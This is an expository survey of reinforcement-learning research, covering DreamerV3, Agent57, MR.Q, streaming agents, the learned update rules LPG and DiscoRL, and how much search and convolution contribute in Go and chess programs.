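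DreamerV3 beat MuZero on Atari overall, but the results varied widely between games. In the score tables of an earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), DreamerV3 scored 26,432 in Private Eye, where MuZero scored 100 after the same number of frames. In Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero scored 51,310 and DreamerV3 scored 24,079.

Some settings also varied between benchmarks. In the 2023 version, the agent trained on each step of experience an average of 32 times on Atari, 512 times on the control tasks and 1,024 times on BSuite. Hafner and colleagues chose these numbers to suit the amount of experience each benchmark allows. They also used a smaller network for the control tasks in that version, and had the agent repeat each action four times on Atari but not in Minecraft. The learning rate, the discount and the loss weights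 stayed the same throughout. More training per step reliably improved results, so a user can set the amount according to the available computing power, without searching for the best value on each task. The action repeat is harder to justify, because it is one of the heuristics that Hessel and colleagues had replaced with a learned component.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

In Minecraft, the player explores a randomly generated world, gathers materials and makes tools. Finding a diamond requires eleven earlier items, from a log to an iron pickaxe. DreamerV3 received one point the first time it obtained each item in an episode of up to 30 minutes. It trained without human examples or a graded series of easier tasks.

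All ten DreamerV3 training runs in Minecraft found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. IMPALA, Rainbow and PPO never found one, although the researchers had tuned the first two for the game. DreamerV3 averaged 9.1 points per episode, against 7.1 for IMPALA, the best of the other three. At the end of training, DreamerV3 still found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes.

Scientific American (2025) reports that DreamerV3 takes about nine days of continuous play to find a diamond, while an expert takes 20 to 30 minutes. The nine days are probably computing time, since a full run took 8.9 days on one graphics chip with 64 copies of the game. At 20 steps per second, 100 million steps amount to about 58 days of play.

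People also made the task easier by including one-step crafting among the 25 actions and making blocks break much faster than usual. In the ordinary game, a player may have to hold a button for 400 steps to break a block. Hafner and colleagues calculate that an agent choosing randomly among 25 actions would do this with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰. They mention learned action repeats as a possible solution, but consider the problem peripheral to what makes Minecraft interesting. The learned repeat from 2019 would not have been enough, since even if the agent repeated every action for the maximum of six steps, it would have to make the same choice 67 times in a row.

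An earlier system, VPT (video pretraining), found diamonds at the normal block-breaking speed, but it learned from recordings of human players and used 720 graphics chips for nine days. DreamerV3 found diamonds without human examples, but in a version of the game that people had adapted for learning.

### Choosing a horizon for each game

DreamerV3's fixed horizon of 333 decisions may be too short for some games. In Skiing, the agent scored −29,965, far below random play at −17,098. The game gives all its reward at the end, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate, so the agent has to connect a mistake with a much later result.

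Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) dealt with such games in *Agent57* by letting the agent choose its horizon and how much to explore. The agent learns 32 policies in one network, each with its own discount and its own weight on a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The discounts range from 0.99 to 0.9999, which correspond to horizons of 100 to 10,000 decisions. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 Atari games. MuZero had beaten it in 51 and R2D2 in 52.

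Before each episode, a bandit algorithm picks one of the 32 policies. Bandit algorithms choose repeatedly among options whose rewards are unknown at first, favouring those that have done well while still trying the others. Here the reward is the undiscounted game score. The algorithm uses only recent episodes, because a policy that was useless early in training may become the best one later. Meta-gradients adjust a discount using short stretches of play, whereas the bandit evaluates it using whole games, which suits Skiing better but gives only one result per episode.

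Agent57 needed a great deal of experience. According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), it averaged 2,778 points in Asterix after a billion frames, below the human tester's 8,503, and 763,477 after 90 billion. Its successor, MEME, reached 861,781 after 200 million frames. Agent57 also used the standard Atari preprocessing, and doubling the stretch of experience used to train its memory helped in Solaris. Agent57 is therefore good evidence that adaptive settings work across different games, but not across different kinds of task.

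### Does a general agent need to imagine?

Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that world models help mainly through the internal representation they produce, rather than through imagined experience. Their agent, MR.Q, converts each situation and action into a list of numbers, called features, and trains these features to predict the reward, the next situation's features and whether the episode ends. A value function and a policy then learn from the features, using only real experience.

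The researchers prove that, in a simplified linear version, learning values directly and calculating them from a learned model give the same answer. The error in the values is at most 1/(1 − γ) times a measure of the model's prediction errors, so features that allow good predictions also allow accurate values. The working agent uses nonlinear networks, so this guarantee no longer holds. When they made the value function linear again, performance fell sharply on every benchmark.

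Using the same settings throughout, MR.Q learned 118 tasks: 57 Atari games, 28 Control Suite tasks, each learned once from measurements and once from images, and five walking and running tasks from the Gym collection. MR.Q had the best average score on both versions of the Control Suite and came slightly behind TD7, a specialised agent, on Gym. DreamerV3 beat MR.Q on Atari, using 40 times as many parameters. But it did worse on Gym than the older specialist TD3, and it failed to learn the Control Suite tasks with a simulated dog or humanoid.

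These results weaken the case that a general agent needs a full world model for the standard benchmarks. Imagination or planning could still help with harder problems. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that MR.Q isn't equipped for tasks that require long exploration or memory, and they did not test it on Minecraft.

### What tuning on a benchmark suite can hide

Symlog is still an inductive bias, and its effect depends on the unit of reward. It barely changes numbers well below 1 but strongly compresses those far above it. The limit of 1 in the return normalisation also makes the unit matter. If a designer counted the same rewards in millions of points, returns between 0 and 500 would become returns between 0 and 0.0005. DreamerV3 would not scale them up, and the bonus for random actions could outweigh the benefit of playing well. PopArt would adapt to the new unit.

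DreamerV3 thus assumes that rewards worth pursuing are not tiny. This assumption is much broader than a clipping range or a step size tuned for one game, and a designer can usually satisfy it by choosing sensible units. In that sense, symlog contains less domain knowledge than a tuned setting. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 also uses a fixed formula, so having a fixed formula does not alone make symlog general.

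Researchers also choose such devices by trying them. Hafner and colleagues rejected several other ways of normalising returns because they couldn't find settings that were stable across domains. Their final design therefore contains some information about the benchmarks, even though nobody retuned it for each one. A setting that has to work on 150 tasks can't encode much about any one of them, but it can still depend on what they have in common. Most of the tasks are simulations that researchers had already made suitable for reinforcement learning. Minecraft comes closest to an independent test, because training took too long for extensive tuning.

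Fujimoto and colleagues' tests of their agent MR.Q show that the effect of a design choice can depend on the benchmark. MR.Q predicts rewards by assigning probabilities to widely spaced values, as DreamerV3 does. Replacing this method with ordinary squared error lowered its human-normalised Atari score by 79 percentage points but slightly raised its average Gym score. A team that tested only on Gym could reasonably have discarded the method. The researchers developed MR.Q with all four benchmarks in mind, so their results do not show how well it would do on a fifth.

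Evidence from outside the usual benchmark suites is still limited. *Flying on Imagination* (2026) reports that one configuration of a DreamerV3-style world model worked across several simulated drone environments without retuning. But the researchers first searched over network sizes and training lengths, and all the environments required the same kind of navigation.

### Learning from a single stream of experience

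DreamerV3 and MR.Q store past experience and train on it repeatedly, and the 2019 agent relied on parallel copies of each game. The agents in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) use neither stored experience nor parallel copies. They learn from each step as it happens and then discard it.

Shrinking the memory of existing agents to one step did not work. DQN, PPO and SAC (another actor-critic method) performed close to random overall on 58 Atari games and 50 control tasks, even with the best of 30 configurations for each task. When an agent learns from a stream instead of batches, an unusual experience can change the whole network at once because its effect isn't averaged with those of many others.

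The researchers' recipe, Stream-X, rescales observations and rewards using running statistics, keeps the signals inside the network at a steady size, and limits each update. In a revised version of the paper, the limit works as follows. For every parameter, the agent stores a slowly fading maximum v of the changes u that the learning rule has proposed:

v ← max(βv, |u|)  
w ← w + αu/v

No parameter w can move by more than the step size α in one step. If v is 2, a proposed change of 0.5 moves the parameter by 0.25α. If the proposed change is 100, v jumps to 100 and the parameter moves by α. But a later proposed change of 0.5 then moves the parameter by only 0.005α, and with β at 0.99995, v takes almost 14,000 steps to halve. The 2024 version used a single limit for the whole network, which made each parameter's steps smaller as the network grew.

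Elsayed and colleagues separated development from testing more clearly than most. They developed the recipe on five control tasks and then applied it unchanged to the other 45. For Atari, they chose the settings on MinAtar, a set of simplified games, and only then ran the full games. The streaming agents often performed about as well as agents with large memories, but PPO or SAC with its usual memory scored best on 31 of the 50 control tasks.

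Their method is general in a narrower sense than DreamerV3. They used one algorithm for Atari and another for control, with different step sizes. On Atari, they did not clip rewards, but they still used small grey images, stacked four frames, repeated each action for four frames and ended the episode when the agent lost a life.

The benefit is clearest where parallel copies are impossible. A four-legged robot learned to turn towards a target direction during 11 hours in a busy laboratory, though it relied on a pretrained vision network to process its camera images. In a simulation where the floor became slippery or rough every 2 million steps, the streaming agent recovered after each change, while SAC's performance collapsed after the first and never recovered. Another streaming agent learned a version of Pong from the screen on a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory, going from winning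 45% of games to 97%.

### General agents that start from recorded data

Some researchers now try to make agents more general by training them on recorded behaviour. Hansen and colleagues' *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (2026) presents Newt, a single network for 200 control tasks that receives written instructions for each task. Newt first learns from demonstrations and then practises all the tasks together. It outperformed several strong baselines and adapted quickly to new tasks. DreamerV3, by contrast, trains a new network for each task.

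DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, also learns from recordings. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), report that it obtained diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game. Agents that learn from recordings start with examples of behaviour that someone had to collect, so they provide little evidence about how well an agent with fixed settings can learn from scratch.

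## Can the learning rule itself be learned instead of designed?

The adaptive agent from 2019 could adjust the discount inside its update rule, but people had written the rule itself, as they did for MuZero and DreamerV3. DeepMind has since built systems that learn most of the update rule. The rule it published in 2020 worked on Atari but was weaker than ordinary A2C. The rule it published in 2025 beat MuZero on Atari and also worked in games it had not been trained on. In both cases, people still made many choices, including which tasks to learn the rule from.

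### What the usual rule assumes

An actor-critic agent predicts values and corrects them using temporal differences. Collecting reward requires neither. A value sums up the whole future in one number, so a situation that brings 5 points for certain has the same value as one that brings 0 or 10 with equal probability. The value also doesn't show how soon the reward will come. Researchers predict values because this has worked well for decades, but some other prediction might help an agent learn faster.

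In most earlier work on learning an update rule, the system learned how to change the policy but still relied on a value function that people had defined. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues set out to learn both what the agent should predict and how it should use the predictions.

### Learned Policy Gradient

Their rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), is a neural network that trains other networks. The agent it trains has a policy and a prediction y, a list of 30 numbers to which nobody has assigned a meaning. LPG works through the last 20 steps of play in reverse order, because how good an action was depends on what happened afterwards. At each step its inputs are the reward, whether the episode ended, the discount factor, the probability the agent gave to its chosen action, and y for the current and next situations. It outputs a number π̂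 and a target ŷ, and the agent moves its parameters in the direction

π̂ ∇ log π(a|s) − α ∇ KL(y(s) ‖ ŷ)

The first term has the same form as A2C's policy update. A2C calculates the multiplier from the return and the critic's prediction, whereas LPG outputs the multiplier π̂ directly. The second term, weighted by α, moves the agent's prediction towards the target, and KL measures how far apart the two are.

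LPG's inputs include neither the screen image nor which action the agent took, so it can train agents in any environment with a reward and cannot memorise what a particular game looks like.

LPG starts with random parameters, so the updates it produces at first are useless. To train it, Oh and colleagues ran 960 agents in parallel, each in one of 15 toy environments. Ten of the environments were small grids with objects to collect or avoid. The other five were chains of 5 to 50 steps, and in most of them the first action determined a reward at the end. After every five updates to the agents, they calculated how a slightly different rule would have changed the agents' rewards, and adjusted LPG accordingly. This is the meta-gradient method used for the discount, applied to a whole network instead of one or two settings.

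LPG outperformed A2C on most of these training tasks. A variant that learned only the policy update and used an ordinary value function did much worse, so learning what to predict was essential to LPG's success.

Oh and colleagues then investigated what the 30 numbers represented. They fixed a policy, used LPG to train only the predictions, and fitted a small network to calculate values from y. On new grids, this network recovered the true values at a discount of 0.995 almost as accurately as temporal-difference learning did. It also recovered the values for shorter horizons, down to a discount of 0.9, which cannot be reliably calculated from a single long-horizon value. The designers' old choice to predict values therefore looks sensible, because the search could have produced a rule that predicted something else, but the rule it found predicts something close to a value function, with several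 horizons instead of one.

On Atari, agents trained with LPG beat the human tester in 14 of the 57 games. LPG did better than A2C in Tutankham, but it learned slowly in Breakout, settled on a poor strategy in Yars' Revenge and remained behind A2C overall. Its Atari performance is still surprising because the rule was learned mostly on tasks so small that the agent could store its policy in a table.

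LPG's development did rely partly on Atari and on existing algorithms. Oh and colleagues chose the final rule and its settings based on scores in Breakout and Boxing, and added a hand-written correction to the policy update because it helped slightly on Atari. They also calculated the meta-gradients using A2C with an ordinary value function, which LPG itself had no access to.

### How DiscoRL works

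Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) presented a much larger version of this approach, DiscoRL, in the *Nature* paper *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. It learns a rule as follows:

1. Each agent in a large population plays its own game. Its network outputs a policy and extra predictions with no fixed meaning.
2. A second network, the meta-network, takes the agent's outputs and rewards over a stretch of play and produces a target for the policy and for each prediction.
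3. The agent adjusts its parameters to bring its outputs closer to the targets. If it moves left with probability 0.5 and the target is 0.7, it becomes more likely to move left.
4. The system measures how well the updated agents play. It then traces this result back through their updates to find how the meta-network should change.

All the agents share one meta-network, so the rule has to work for many games at once. Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that each agent lasted between 20 million and 200 million steps before a new one replaced it. The rule therefore also has to suit agents at different stages of learning. When this process ends, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

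DiscoRL's agent also predicts the value of each action, and people defined both what that prediction means and how the network represents it, instead of leaving these to be learned. LPG had no predefined value function, so in this respect DiscoRL has more built in, although it is the stronger system.

### What the learned rule achieved

The researchers first trained a rule called Disco57 on the 57 Atari games. Its interquartile mean was 13.86, higher than that of any existing hand-designed rule, including MuZero's. This is the average human-normalised score without the lowest and highest quarters of the results, so a typical result was almost 14 times the human tester's score.

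This comparison favours Disco57 because it learned its rule on the same 57 games. The designers of MuZero and other agents also used Atari to judge their ideas, but they gained far less information about the games that way than billions of steps of direct training provide. Results on unfamiliar games are better evidence that the rule is general. Disco57 beat the published methods on ProcGen and was competitive in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional survival game. It would have come third in a 2021 competition on NetHack, a dungeon game displayed as text, although it did not use the special subtasks and extra rewards that the leading entries used.

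Oh and colleagues then added the 16 ProcGen games and 30 tasks in 3D worlds to the training set, bringing it to 103 environments. The resulting rule, Disco103, did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better elsewhere, reaching human-level scores in Crafter. Crafter, NetHack and the puzzle game Sokoban were still independent tests of the rule, but ProcGen and the 3D worlds no longer were, because it had been trained on them. Increasing the number, variety and complexity of the training environments each improved the learned rule.

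According to Gaspard, the best version of Disco57 appeared after about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion in total. That is as much experience as three full training runs on every game, which is little compared with the years of trial and error behind hand-designed rules. But discovering the rules took a lot of computation. Disco103 used 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, about 320 times as many core-hours as LPG, which used 16 cores of an older type for about 24 hours.

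Oh and colleagues found that the free predictions carried information about important events in the fairly near future, such as large rewards and changes in how random the policy would be. A value function averages over such events, so the predictions did not simply duplicate it. Perhaps they came to carry this information because DiscoRL already had a value function, whereas LPG had to find its own.

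### What people still designed

| Part of DiscoRL | What people chose |
|---|---|
| Agent's outputs | A policy, free predictions of a fixed size, and a value for each action |
| Meta-objective | A good rule is one whose agents collect a lot of reward in the training environments |
| Optimiser | A standard gradient method, with a step size, that moves the agent's outputs towards their targets |
| Architecture | Recurrent networks for the rule, convolutional networks for agents that learn from images |
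| Environments | 57 Atari games, later 103 tasks |

The value prediction shows how detailed these choices are. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) describes the value output of the published Disco103 rule as probabilities for 601 evenly spaced points between −300 and 300. Before placing a return on this scale, the agent compresses it with the same formula as MuZero. The human-chosen scale therefore cuts off returns beyond about 59,000.

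Luo tried other versions of this scale in Catch, a simple game where the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. Agents with a compressed, an uncompressed and a narrower scale all scored between 0.997 and 1, where 1 is perfect play. The choice of scale therefore makes little difference in an easy game with ordinary rewards, but it could matter more in an Atari game where scores reach hundreds of thousands.

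### Disco103 in other researchers' tests

Disco103 has a memory that lasts through an agent's whole training and seems to adjust to the scale of rewards, a job for which Hessel and colleagues had used PopArt. Luo multiplied the rewards in Catch by different constants, and agents trained with Disco103 kept a score of at least 0.8 for every constant from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo erased the memory after each update, they reached that score only for constants from 1 to 1,000, so the memory makes agents less sensitive to small rewards. In a longer version of Catch, the memory widened the usable range by only a factor of ten.

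Disco103 had no clear advantage in exploration. Luo tested it in DeepSea, a grid where the agent finds the reward only by making the right choice at every step. At a depth of 12 steps, Disco103 solved the task in 12 of 15 runs, while A2C and DQN each solved it in 11. None of them solved deeper grids reliably. Luo also reversed the effects of the actions in Catch halfway through training. DQN did slightly better than Disco103 after the change when both had equally large stores of old experience. Disco103 seemed to recover better when DQN had the larger store.

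Disco103, the best rule for large agents with long training, was also less impressive with small agents. Gaspard compared it with DQN on two control tasks and four Atari games, using small networks that, on Atari, received the game's 128 bytes of memory instead of images. After 4 million steps, Disco103 had a higher mean score in Q*bert (874 against 409) and Seaquest (441 against 389), but DQN was ahead in the other four tasks. In Breakout, DQN scored 9.2 and Disco103 scored 1.6. These agents had much less experience than those in DeepMind's evaluation, and Gaspard used a single step size for all the learned rules, so better tuning might change the ranking.

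*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tested Disco103 on cooperative tasks, where the problem keeps changing because each agent's partner is also learning. It compared Disco103 mainly with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. In Overcooked, where two cooks prepare soup in a cramped kitchen, MAPPO agents scored 18.5 with the partners they had trained with but only 3.0 with unfamiliar partners, while Disco103 agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. The MAPPO agents had adopted rigid routines, and with new partners they collided or got in each other's way 28% of the time, compared with 13% for Disco103 agents.

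In a navigation task, however, the team's score was a misleading measure of Disco103. The team improved by 1.07 points after a short training run. Luo and Li then paired the trained agent with its partner's original, untrained version, and the score was 0.12 points below that of two untrained agents. The gain must have come from the partner, or from habits that worked only for that pair. With eight times as much training, Disco103's team narrowly overtook MAPPO's. The two methods also differed in their networks and in how they reused experience, so the results do not isolate the effect of the learned rule, but they do show that a rule trained on single-player tasks can remain useful when the agent's partner is also learning.

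### Rules written by language models

*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares finding an update rule by training a neural network with several alternatives. One is to train a second network to copy the first network's outputs, and another is to search for a short formula that does so. A third is to ask a language model to write a better algorithm, test it, and give the model the result before its next attempt. The paper applies these methods to four learned components, including LPG, though not every method suited every component.

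The language model did best when it could start from a good human algorithm with few inputs. In one experiment, it had to replace the part of PPO that discourages large policy changes. Its versions did worse than the neural networks on the training tasks but best on new ones. Goldie and colleagues attribute this to the versions' similarity to PPO, which works in many environments. The model did badly when asked to write a feed-forward optimiser with many unusual inputs. Goldie and colleagues did not try it on LPG because they had no established algorithm of that form for it to start from.

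Neural networks handled many inputs best, but they needed far more experience and were almost impossible to interpret. Copying LPG into another network, without any new experience, improved average performance on unfamiliar games. The copying may have smoothed out quirks that LPG had learned from its grid worlds. Goldie and colleagues trained each component only once, so small differences between the methods could be due to chance.

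In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus write update rules as code, either by rewriting one component of an existing rule or by combining two rules. The researchers tried to steer the models away from familiar designs by banning actor-critic methods, temporal-difference learning and bootstrapping in the instructions. They trained agents with every new rule on five tasks, with five random starting points each, and kept the rules that scored well. One search of ten generations took about 300 hours on four graphics chips.

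The best two rules came from GPT-5.2. In both, the agent learns a model of its environment and plans a few steps ahead. In one, the policy then learns to imitate the plans. The table compares this rule's average returns with those of standard methods on some of the ten test tasks. Higher is better.

| Task | Planning rule | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −106 | −128 | not applicable |
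| Swimmer | 248 | 95 | 88 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,408 | 1,579 | 4,989 |
| Walker2d | 1,604 | 3,163 | 4,595 |

These scores show that an agent can learn some standard tasks well without a value function. Adding a value function to the planning rule made its results more consistent across runs but lowered its best scores on all three tasks tested. The scores somewhat overstate the agents' performance because they come from the best moment in each training run, after a search for good settings. Agents trained with the new rules often reached a high score and then declined.

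Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that their rules recombine existing ideas. The language models had learned about planning and imitation from human writing, and the ban on value functions was also a human choice. Using a language model can reduce the work of designing a rule, but the design still draws on a great deal of human knowledge about algorithms.

### Has the bias gone or only moved?

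A learned rule still has an inductive bias, since no learner can do without one. The disagreement is about whether people still supply it.

DiscoRL gives some support to the view that designers supply much less knowledge when the learning rule is itself learned. No designer specified that it should predict how random the policy would soon become. Disco57, which was learned on Atari games, was also useful in NetHack, where the observations and actions are different, and LPG succeeded on Atari after training on toy problems. Both rules therefore captured something about how to learn, not just how to play particular games.

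But a learned rule depends strongly on its training environments. Adding the delayed-reward chains to LPG's grid worlds considerably improved its results on Atari, and Disco103, which was trained on a broader set of tasks than Disco57, performed better. People still chose those environments and tasks. Oh and colleagues predicted in 2020 that if learned rules succeeded, research would shift from designing algorithms to building suitable sets of environments. They also warned that a learned rule could pick up unintended biases from those environments.

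Much of the bias has therefore moved into the environments, which changes what people need to know. Someone who writes an update rule has to work out how an agent should respond to a delayed reward, while someone who adds a task with delayed rewards only has to recognise that such tasks matter and can leave the solution to the meta-network. The resulting assumptions are harder to find, however. Anyone can see what the temporal-difference formula leaves out by reading it, but Luo needed a long series of experiments to learn what Disco103's memory does.

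Gaspard also tried to remove human-designed games from the training. He followed DiscoRL's procedure but used 16 environments in which neural networks with random parameters determined what each action did and how much reward it brought. The resulting rule did better than its untrained version on all 26 test games, including six that people had designed. On those six, it scored below DQN on all of them and below Disco103 on five. It had trained for only 225 million steps, less than a hundredth of Disco57's experience, so its lower scores may be due to too little training, unsuitable environments or both.

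Human choices also shaped these random games. Gaspard made half of the reward depend on whether the agent followed a randomly generated strategy, so that every step would give it something to learn from. He also used Double DQN, a hand-designed algorithm, to select the games, keeping only those in which it learned to beat simple patterns of actions.

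## Which built-in parts stayed in these systems, and are they necessary?

AlphaZero used no human games or Go-specific features, but it still had a tree search, a convolutional network, an encoding of the board and the rules of each game. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that it played so well partly because of these built-in parts. Later experiments support him on search, which still seems necessary for training the strongest chess and Go programs, though a trained network can play well without it. The experiments are evidence against his view on convolution, at least in chess. MuZero's search worked without being given the rules, but every system in this series still learned from a clear score.

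### The argument that AlphaZero was no blank slate

Marcus describes the abilities of any agent, natural or artificial, with the formula

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero, and a would be something minimal, such as a rule for adjusting parameters after a reward. The no-free-lunch theorems show that a can't be zero, and he cites a 1992 paper by Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat for the same conclusion about r. The dispute is therefore about how small these quantities can be. His argument has four steps:

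1. DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as evidence that a system can master very hard problems with almost nothing built in.
2. People had in fact built in a great deal, including the tree search, the convolutional layers, the board and the rules.
3. DeepMind's earlier Atari agent, DQN, had less built in. It had no rules, no tree search, and no representation of the game beyond the screen, the score and the joystick. It presumably could not have mastered Go.
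4. AlphaZero's strength therefore comes partly from its extra structure, and it illustrates "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

The second step is correct, and Silver and colleagues themselves listed the rules and the board's structure among the knowledge they kept. They did not count tree search as knowledge of Go, whereas Marcus counts any algorithm the program did not learn.

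Marcus's third step is weaker. He suspects that DeepMind tried the Atari agent on Go and never published the failure, but he has no evidence. His guess that it would have failed is reasonable, since Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote in 2019 that methods without planning were still far behind in chess and Go. But DQN and AlphaZero also differed in their networks and training, so comparing them cannot show that the search or the rules made the difference. Marcus acknowledges that his case for built-in structure is weaker than his case against the "blank slate" label.

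AlphaZero was not a blank slate, but DeepMind could argue that the parts it kept were more general than the ones it removed. An input that marks ladders is useful only in Go, while a tree search can help wherever a program can predict the results of its actions, and convolution came from image recognition. The rules of the game were the most specific part left, and MuZero then removed them from the search.

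Marcus expected that one system for both board games and Atari would need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's separate systems had. MuZero handled both with a search that DQN lacked, but without the rules that AlphaZero's search used. In Marcus's formula, r, which includes the rules of a game, became smaller, while a, the algorithm, stayed large. This fits both DeepMind's claim about domain knowledge and Marcus's claim that the algorithm matters, but it leaves open whether each remaining part is needed.

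### What search contributes

When AlphaGo Zero played without search, its rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055. That is still close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015, which searched using 176 graphics chips. But AlphaGo Zero's network had learned by imitating the results of searches, so the drop shows the value of search during play, not during training.

*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes an open reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go that beat four of the world's top 30 professionals 20–0. Even after training had finished, doubling the number of simulations per move added about 200 Elo points. With twice the simulations, the program won 80–90% of its games as White but only 55–75% as Black, and doubling gave Black almost no advantage in the largest searches.

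Tian and colleagues also ran ablations on details that the DeepMind papers had left open, and the results show that people have to tune tree search even though it is a general method. The AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers don't give a value for the constant c, which sets how much the search explores. Of the three values Tian and colleagues tried in shortened training runs, 1.5 clearly worked best. Another constant, the "virtual loss", is a temporary penalty that stops parallel searches from all exploring the same move. A penalty of 0.5 worked as well as the default of 1, but with 0.1 the program won only 22% of its games against the default version.

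One of these ablations supports removing a part. AlphaZero had dropped AlphaGo Zero's rule that each new network must beat the old one before replacing it. Tian and colleagues trained a small network with each procedure for 12 hours, and the one trained with AlphaZero's procedure beat the other 100–0. They attribute the result to speed, because the self-play machines no longer had to wait for one another.

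Search during play matters much less on Atari. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following its policy. Its mean score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations and then levelled off. MuZero also learned Ms. Pac-Man with only six simulations per move in training, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, though it learned faster with more simulations. When they replaced its search-based training with Q-learning, the method R2D2 uses, the final score matched R2D2's and was far below that of the original MuZero.

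Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated the uses of search more systematically in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They tested MuZero on two Atari games, a simplified Pac-Man, the puzzle game Sokoban, Go on a 9 × 9 board and controlling three simulated bodies. The scores in the table are scaled so that an untrained policy gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

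| Where the agent used its full tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead to produce training targets) | 46.7% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Only to produce training targets | 68.5% |
| For both of these | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training, where it gave the policy better targets and led the agent to more useful experience. In the final test, search helped strongly only in 9 × 9 Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part pendulum upright. The exact percentages are probably biased somewhat towards the full version, because Hamrick and colleagues tuned the settings for it and then used the same settings for the other versions.

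The search used in training could also be quite simple. Search trees only two steps deep gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, and depth made little difference in most other tasks. Running too many simulations during training often hurt performance.

A search that ignored the policy and tried every action in turn performed disastrously, even with a perfect simulator. The value function had little training on the results of bad moves, so it sometimes greatly overestimated their value. The search and the learned policy therefore depend on each other.

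### Chess without search

DeepMind tested how well a network could play chess without searching. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the probability of winning after each legal move. The program plays the move with the highest predicted probability.

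The program reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2,895 against human players on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings differ because people resign lost positions while programs play on, because programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and because the two pools of players may not be comparable.

They also held a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program built on AlphaZero's method. Each competed in separate versions, either with its search or with only one part of its network.

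| Program | Move probabilities only | Value of the position after each move | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The new network scored 2,299 in this tournament, far above AlphaZero's network but about the same as Leela's move probabilities. Search added at least 440 points each to AlphaZero's and Leela's scores.

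The network had learned from Stockfish 16, an engine that searches. Ruoss and colleagues took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish search each legal move for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken one processor about 8,864 days. Stockfish, playing with the same 50-millisecond searches, was rated 2,711, which gives the network an expected score of about 9% against it. The researchers don't know whether a larger network would close the gap.

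The program also used some search during play. When several moves all looked certain to win, it sometimes switched between them without finishing the game. So if its five best moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%, it checked this with Stockfish, a chess engine that uses search, and played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest.

A network can thus take over much of the work of a search, but only after another program has done a great deal of searching to train it. Leela's network also learned from search, since a tree search chose the moves in its training games (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025). None of these results comes from a strong chess or Go program trained without search.

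The network may also have learned to look ahead internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports signs of this in one of Leela's networks. If so, training moved part of the search from the hand-written program into the network's parameters.

### Whether the network has to be convolutional

Marcus wrote that he would be "astonished" if DeepMind could build a version that worked as well, with comparable training time, without convolution or something else that recognises the same pattern in different places on the board. He was thinking of Go, where experts know many local patterns that mean roughly the same thing wherever they occur.

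Chess is a harder case for convolution. A filter that covers 3 × 3 squares passes information only one square further with each layer, so seven layers are needed to connect a bishop in one corner with a piece in the opposite corner. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can connect them in a single layer. Each square i gives every other square j a score, for example

e_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d + b_ij

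where q_i and k_j are lists of d numbers that the network calculates from what is on the two squares, and b_ij depends on where the squares are. Square i then takes in more information from the squares with higher scores. Without b_ij or some other signal of position, the network could not tell a neighbouring square from a distant one.

Convolution is not necessary for top-level chess. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a small transformer on self-play games from an earlier Leela run. Playing without search, it was 485 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero's convolutional network and needed about an eighth of the computation per move. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) reported that an improved design had added over 100 Elo points to Leela's strength with search, and that Leela had beaten Stockfish in major computer tournaments.

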